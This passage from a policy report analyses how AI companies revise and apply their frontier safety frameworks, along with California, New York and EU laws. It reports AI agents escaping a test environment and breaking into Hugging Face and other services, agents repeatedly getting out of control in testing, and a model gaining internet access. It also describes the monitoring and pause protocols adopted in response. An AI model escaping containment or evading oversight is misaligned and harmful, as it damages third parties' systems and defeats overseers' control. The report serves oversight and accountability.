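Many of the commitments that companies loosened were already vague, as the low scores reflect, so weakening them lost less than it might seem. The low scores also show how much the industry loses when a good commitment disappears. The first version of OpenAI's framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk and described its existing list as almost certainly incomplete. By late 2025, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI now keeps a list of less developed risks to research, which replaces part of the old commitment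 but not the promise to search for more.

### How reliable are the counts?

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, coded them first under written rules, and Zhu then reviewed part of its work. As a check, Claude repeated the whole exercise three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. The models' coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which direction it went. Agreement was much lower on whether a company had announced a change or partly announced it, and fell below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

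When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore more trustworthy, at least as a measure of what a consistent reader of this kind would find. Zhu also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements. Independent human coders could test all of this fairly easily, because the data are public.

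The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text, because splitting one promise into three parts turns one unexplained change into three. When Zhu counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is also no comparison group, so AI companies may be no worse at explaining their revisions than banks or airlines, though it would still be hard to hold them to their commitments.

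### Why a weaker commitment may not be dilution

Zhu measured whether a change binds a company less tightly. Whether the change is learning or dilution depends on whether it serves the framework's purpose, which Zhu did not measure. Anthropic's removal of its rule about a fourfold increase in effective scale counts as a weakening, but replacing the rule with regular Risk Reports was plausibly learning. Google DeepMind might defend removing its "2x" in a similar way, since nobody could measure the rate well. But Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own threshold in 2026 and defined it more precisely, which suggests that Google DeepMind had alternatives to making its definition vaguer.

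xAI gave no reasons for its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned anything. California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can still leave out individual changes.

A count also gives every change the same weight. Anthropic's promise to pause and Microsoft's six-monthly discussion each count once, though hardly anyone would have noticed if Microsoft had dropped its discussion altogether. A stronger commitment is also not always an improvement. Meta's 57 additions may make its framework safer, or they may mostly add paperwork, as environmental impact statements did.

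The five companies with only one version show no drift by this method. Magic published its framework in July 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA published theirs in February 2025. None had issued a new version by September 2026, although the most capable models were by then far stronger than those of early 2025. These frameworks may have drifted furthest in the political scientists' sense, in which a rule drifts when it stays the same while circumstances change.

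## What happens to a framework inside the company that adopts it?

A company can ignore a strict rule that remains in its framework, or do more than the framework requires. Zhu's counts of textual changes can't detect either. Evidence about practice is harder to get because it depends on what insiders disclose, what companies admit after an accident, and the few cases where someone can compare a published test score with a written limit.

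### How the ASL-3 standard worked at Anthropic

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. For deployment, the standard required strong resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions. Karnofsky believes the models would not have become as resistant without the standard.

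Researchers at Anthropic prioritized filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy had created a need for them. But most of the work came afterwards. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure companies offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms followed the same rules. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities, and did not all agree about what was dangerous.

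The Economic Development Administration had a similar problem in Oakland, where too many busy people had to agree. Anthropic gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a say in decisions across the company that might weaken the protections. The policy also made clear to everyone that the leadership had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who put it at risk could expect objections. Karnofsky thinks the policy got most of its force this way, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

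Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought it met the standard. The people writing it had to collect information from all over the company, and in the process they found where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This put modest pressure on ordinary decisions that no outsider would have heard about.

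The security half of the standard went less well, partly because staff interpreted "ASL-3 security" in two ways. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the model weights be unable to steal them. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the first interpretation unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the second even without one of its main security projects, a limit on how fast data can leave its network, which makes a very large file like the weights slow to copy.

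He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. If so, staff focused on the measure and partly neglected its purpose, even though everyone was trying to comply.

### The pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

ASL-4 gave staff a much less workable target. They generally took it to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was much the same. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time, but they no longer felt the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work.

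Karnofsky thought a forced halt would bring the public little benefit. He says the prospect of one also put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the people assessing the models to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards would be strong enough.

Pressure like this can affect honest people. Suppose a model at Alder, the invented AI company, gets mixed results on a test of weapons knowledge. If crossing the threshold means turning on an existing filter, the testers will probably conclude that the model has crossed it. But if it means a year without a new product, they will ask whether the test was realistic and propose a better one that takes six months. Both the question and the proposal are sensible, but nobody at Alder would have asked for a better test if the first result had been reassuring.

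Anthropic's own decisions fit this pattern, although there are only two to compare. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 protections without proof that its models were dangerous. In February 2026 it was also unsure whether its newest model had crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but it decided that the model had not. The company chose caution when the safeguards were practical. The second judgement may still have been correct.

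Karnofsky concludes that a policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 experience only partly supports this. It is one success at one company, and under the old policy a release could still have been held up if the protections weren't ready. Anthropic's Roadmap is now supposed to motivate staff only through the fear of embarrassment, and the ASL-3 experience can't show that they would have worked as hard for that reason alone.

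### Releases that seemed to break the rules

xAI's limit on dishonesty, which it dropped in June 2026, relied on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when someone puts pressure on it to lie. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks these policies, that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the limit in August 2025. The model scored 71.9%, well over the permitted 50%.

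xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. People do rely on a chatbot's statements in ways that they don't rely on a programming tool's. But Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. If the framework had no exception for coding models, and Gallagher mentions none, then xAI broke its own rule almost immediately. It could have written the exception a week earlier.

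The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also puts it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the model was *dishonest* 49% of the time. The limit may have worked the second time, by prompting xAI to lower the score before release. But a score one point below the limit could equally result from training towards the test, or from luck.

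OpenAI's dispute was about the wording of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous, and that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

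On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that the company couldn't reliably detect. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both examined the text and did not find it ambiguous. This is a fairly clear example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Before the release, no outside body could settle which reading was correct.

The case against Google is weaker. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini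 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on it. Google may well have done the required testing, but its spokesperson first treated a much stronger system as one it had already assessed, and for a week the public had no way to tell otherwise.

A watchdog looks for violations, so these cases don't show how often companies follow their rules. But in each case the rule was unclear, and the company that wanted to release the model decided what it meant.

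### OpenAI outgrows its framework

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the document. Constantin reported that most of the text still dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI admitted its monitoring was not running on the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the company had underestimated what the model could do.

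The missing monitoring did not necessarily breach the framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the company won't deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A model below Critical that was not planned for release would fall largely outside both rules. These rules suit a company that mainly worries about what customers might do with a finished product. By 2026 an unreleased model could do serious damage during a test, so the framework had drifted in the political scientists' sense.

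In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

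OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than updating it. Some news reports overstated this as a fifth of all computing power. If half of a company's computing were monitored inference, monitoring would add a tenth to the total. That is still a large recurring overhead, and OpenAI accepted it before writing any of this into a new framework. An organisation that keeps a policy only for show usually publishes the document before it changes the work.

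On the other hand, the new safeguards came only after a serious accident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, but its announcement lists the breach first among the developments that made them urgent.

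### The dispute over the preparedness team

The day before that announcement, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over this work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the company called the change streamlining before a stock market flotation.

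OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, as quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both sides describe roughly the same arrangement and disagree about whether to call it a team. It matters more whether anyone still looks at the risks together. A model that is moderately good at both cyberattacks and automating research might worry someone who saw both results, even if two specialists who each saw one found nothing alarming. Vaughan found this kind of structural secrecy at NASA. A shared manager may prevent it if she gets the full evidence, not just each group's summary.

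The reorganisation may not have changed who makes the formal decisions. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. A company can therefore break up the teams that supply these bodies with evidence without amending its framework.

### From thresholds to safety cases

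OpenAI has also changed its basic method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

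A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under a threshold, staff can continue until a test shows that the model is dangerous, whereas under a safety case they need an argument that continuing is safe, and an ambiguous test result counts against them. This addresses the problem Anthropic had with its thresholds, but people who used to feel pressure to find a model harmless may now feel pressure to find a safety argument good enough.

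The guidelines include some protection against this. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on them, the process goes like this:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers how it is aligning the model, how it is containing it, and how it will monitor it.
2. Someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
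3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company begins a plan to pause every run that relies on it.

The senior leader in charge of a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews. OpenAI would have to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

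The dissenting report is the most promising part, because the contractors who wrote and approved the Nimrod safety case had nobody whose job was to attack it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even outside auditors would be enough. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let progress continue, so companies would probably go ahead dangerously with the reviewers' approval. He also objects that safety cases usually control deployment, although a company's research can be dangerous well before then. OpenAI partly concedes the first objection, and its guidelines partly meet the second because they cover training.

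Dissenting reports also depend on staff being willing to dissent. Around the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) refers to reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak and wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". They believed that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute over their own jobs, and they could be wrong about why they were dismissed. But whatever the real reason, staff who think the rules have changed without notice will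 be careful about dissenting.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned soon afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, he argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models do. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

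By 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. It could also stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone still has to decide whether to give that order, and in August staff had up to half an hour to do so.

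### Three companies' worth of doubt, and three pauses

Two leading companies interrupted work on their strongest models within a year of February 2026, when Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any to slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. Anyone who had read only the revisions would also have predicted that none would stop for safety.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
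|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
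| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Dario Amodei |

The August pause is the best evidence that a framework can influence a company. Forlini notes that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it. The company could have asked for more tests, but it treated the possibility as enough to require its strictest security.

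The breach makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the framework. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the breach. But straight after it, OpenAI stopped some of its models from running code or using the internet, and the company might have paused training in August without any framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the pause as a response to the escape and reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

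OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra in environments that met the new requirements and put much of the rest on hold. This probably satisfies the framework's rule for Critical models, though a stricter reader could object that OpenAI was still designing the safeguards.

OpenAI had released Astra models by mid-September. The Midas Project then complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the complaint is right, OpenAI followed the demanding part of its commitments in August and neglected a much easier part a month later. Haste seems a better explanation for this than a concern only for appearances.

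The September pause followed another containment failure. OpenAI then stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, a change that *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links to a series of incidents. The company seems to have learned from a danger it had just seen. The change also means that the new monitoring and isolation OpenAI had announced a month earlier were not sufficient.

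Anthropic's delay came nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

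The delay counts against the view that a company will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy could have required. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The small figure is not surprising, because other developers and Anthropic's own researchers keep working during the delay.

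The estimate doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated aim was to have better protections in place when training starts. Six weeks of security work could achieve that even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive. But outsiders have no standard for judging whether it did. The old policy, at least in principle, required the company to reach a stated level of protection before going on, whereas this delay ends on a set date.

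Anthropic also still uses its formal policy. The *Financial Times* reported that the company activated part of it before its share sale in November, which suggests that staff still compare models with the written thresholds. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because the policy now seldom requires a halt when a model crosses a threshold. Amodei hopes to formalise the new voluntary steps over time, but for now Anthropic can shorten or drop them without revising the policy.

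## What changes when governments adopt the ideas?

Anthropic can cut its November delay short because no outsider has the power to hold the company to it. A law can give someone that power, and California, New York and the European Union now have laws covering the largest developers' safety frameworks. Governments have also adopted two related ideas, a computing-power threshold for deciding which models deserve attention and a public institute for testing them. Officials changed each idea as they adopted it, sometimes because their aims differed from its authors' and sometimes because a statute is harder to revise than a company policy.

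### What the laws require of a framework

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework.

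SB 53 lets each company decide almost everything in its safety framework. No official judges whether the thresholds are sensible or the safeguards strong enough. A framework with a very high threshold and a promise to hold a meeting when a model crosses it would probably comply. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, describing the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

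This is roughly what the legislature intended. Its stated aim was to create more transparency, and it acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The designers of the first frameworks had hoped for more. Karnofsky wanted a testbed for regulation, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe. But California requires companies to write a framework without requiring any particular if-then commitment, so a company has to stop only if it has said it will.

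New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

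The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, stays closest to the original idea. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels by what a model can do, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is an if-then commitment with a buffer, much like the one in Karnofsky's primer. The company still chooses the levels and decides what counts as acceptable.

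| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company ever stop? | If its framework says so | If its framework says so | If it judges the risk unacceptable |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | Similar to California | At least yearly |
| Account of a revision | Public justification of a material change within 30 days | Similar to California | Changelog saying how and why the text changed |
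| Who sees the framework | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the European and Californian documents have different audiences. European officials can read passages that Californians never will, but journalists and rival researchers can check the Californian documents without requesting access. In California a company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of material removed and keep the original for five years.

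SB 53 gives companies more leeway to revise their frameworks than it appears to. Zhu points out that the law never defines a "material modification", so the company is the first to decide whether its own edit counts. The company also has 30 days after a change to explain it. It could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later, although the report it must publish with the model might reveal the change sooner.

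### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about whether the Preparedness Framework required misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. SB 53 turned what a year earlier would have been an argument about OpenAI's reputation into one about whether the company had broken the law.

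OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy, according to indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover the duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore act on an honest reading of its framework and still be in breach if a court read it differently.

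A commitment that staff could once ignore can now lead to a fine, and someone outside the company can decide what it means. This is an improvement, but the law penalizes only broken promises, so a company can lower its risk by promising less. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, promises two months of laboratory trials before each release, and a competitor promises "appropriate testing". Both run out of time and test for six weeks. Alder has broken the law and its competitor probably hasn't. Alder's lawyers will notice, and the next version of its framework will promise "appropriate testing" too.

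### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document alongside it, an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, the framework might still comply, because SB 53 requires it to describe how the company manages the risks of internal use but sets no standard for managing them. The lack of a standard is important because by 2026 companies were using their strongest models internally for months before release.

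Dario Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. This defense has some merit, because Anthropic's Roadmap includes goals the company was only moderately confident of meeting, and no sensible lawyer would let it put such goals in a document that exposes it to a fine for each failure. If Anthropic had to put everything in one document, it would probably write a cautious one.

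Readers can easily confuse the compliance framework with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most public discussion of Anthropic's promises is about the policy, while the statutory duty to comply applies most clearly to the framework. The framework is also harder to follow over time. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosts them, so readers have no way to check the company's account of what it changed. This is a strange result for a law about transparency, but Anthropic may be meeting its legal duty in full, since it promises a justification within 30 days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the statute.

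SB 53 still covers statements in the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though Anthropic has a separate compliance document, because the law also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore break the law if its voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew it didn't have. Missing a goal that the policy had openly labelled as a goal would not, by itself, make the policy misleading.

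### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, apparently without relying on SB 53. The title page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a much older rule against public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarises the claims on the forum LessWrong and lists none under SB 53. Early in the complaint, California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those could include the Preparedness Framework, but California doesn't name it in the opening argument.

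A prosecutor who wanted to punish OpenAI for poor containment had better tools outside SB 53. Under that law, loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody physically. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only when the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped the state much either, because it had few rules for an unreleased model below the Critical threshold.

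The older laws also allow different remedies. California is asking a court to order OpenAI to fix its testing practices and give up profits from unfair competition. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted one violation per incident, the penalties would total roughly $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as one for each person misled, but the order to fix OpenAI's testing practices would probably matter most.

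Other states had already sued OpenAI. Vinyas notes that most of those cases focus on the deception of ChatGPT's users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims. California also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, when it had missed signs of escaping agents for weeks.

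The allegations against OpenAI have not yet gone to trial, but the legal theory behind them affects every company with a safety framework. Under that theory, a developer can keep its framework vague and still be liable for confident statements in a blog post or interview, and those statements may create more legal risk than the framework does.

### The leaked bill

A month before the suit, *Politico* had published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involve death or serious injury to more than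 50 people or damage above $1 billion. No other agency could suspend a model. The law would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthropic's draft contains a small but clear example of mutation. It takes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must write about. The draft uses them to set the least harm that would let the government intervene. That threshold is reasonable for paperwork but demanding for an emergency power, especially with the word "imminent" added.

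Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The journalist Shakeel Hashim found Anthropic's draft weaker because it made it much harder to block a model and let evaluators certify themselves. Under the draft, a company could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, thought evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. The fee rule doesn't solve that problem, because a strict evaluator can still lose the next contract.

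Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. He pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, when doing so was politically risky. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, but wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove.

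The episode fits Anthropic's mixed record better than it fits a story of betrayal or careless drafting. Anthropic had said since 2023 that its voluntary policy should lead to regulation, and the draft included compulsory outside evaluation and a power to block models, neither of which SB 53 has. But the draft also set conditions for using that power that would seldom affect a company like Anthropic. A developer that helps write its own regulation can sincerely want a law and also want that law to rarely constrain it.

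### From the companies' standards to the state's

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill, he called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with escaped AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draft new rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including an emergency "kill switch".

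The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the governor's announcement. Under them, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing both during training and before release, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. This would fix the weakness in Alder's case, because a company could no longer avoid liability by promising very little.

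By this report's test, California's change of direction looks like learning. When the legislature wrote in SB 53 in 2025 that frontier models might escape control, that was mostly a forecast. By November 2026 the state had dozens of incidents to consider, several of them at a company with a published framework. The recommendations respond directly to these incidents by covering models in training and giving an outsider the authority to stop one.

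They are still only recommendations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on them with the legislature from January. Trahan has published a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a federal minimum for AI rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. The kind of bargaining that removed New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases could easily happen again in California or Congress.

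### The compute threshold

Most of these laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which models they cover. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models above it. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would take a little over three months to perform that many operations.

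Under Biden's order, the 10²⁶ figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it would then update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized a replacement. That ended the process for improving the figure, but California's legislators still wrote it into SB 53 that autumn.

The EU set its figure at 10²⁵, ten times lower. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, shows how much difference that makes. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

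6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

#### Why the number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls to a tenth in 27 months, so matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take only about 10²⁵ by early 2026, and the developer would not have to report the new model to a Californian regulator.

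Other methods further weaken the connection between training compute and a model's ability. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the cost. It can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which improves the results without adding to the training total. SB 53 covers part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses once it is running. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work.

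The compute threshold also covers too many models over time, because cheaper chips let more developers cross it with models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025.

Officials therefore can't keep the threshold up to date without deciding what it is for. They should raise it as the industry grows if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year so that it applies to models at the frontier, which implies raising the threshold. The legislature chose this approach while acknowledging that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

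#### Why keep it?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts, the figure is fairly simple to calculate, and outsiders can roughly check it against a company's chips and electricity. Because compute rises with cost, thresholds also mostly exempt small companies and university laboratories.

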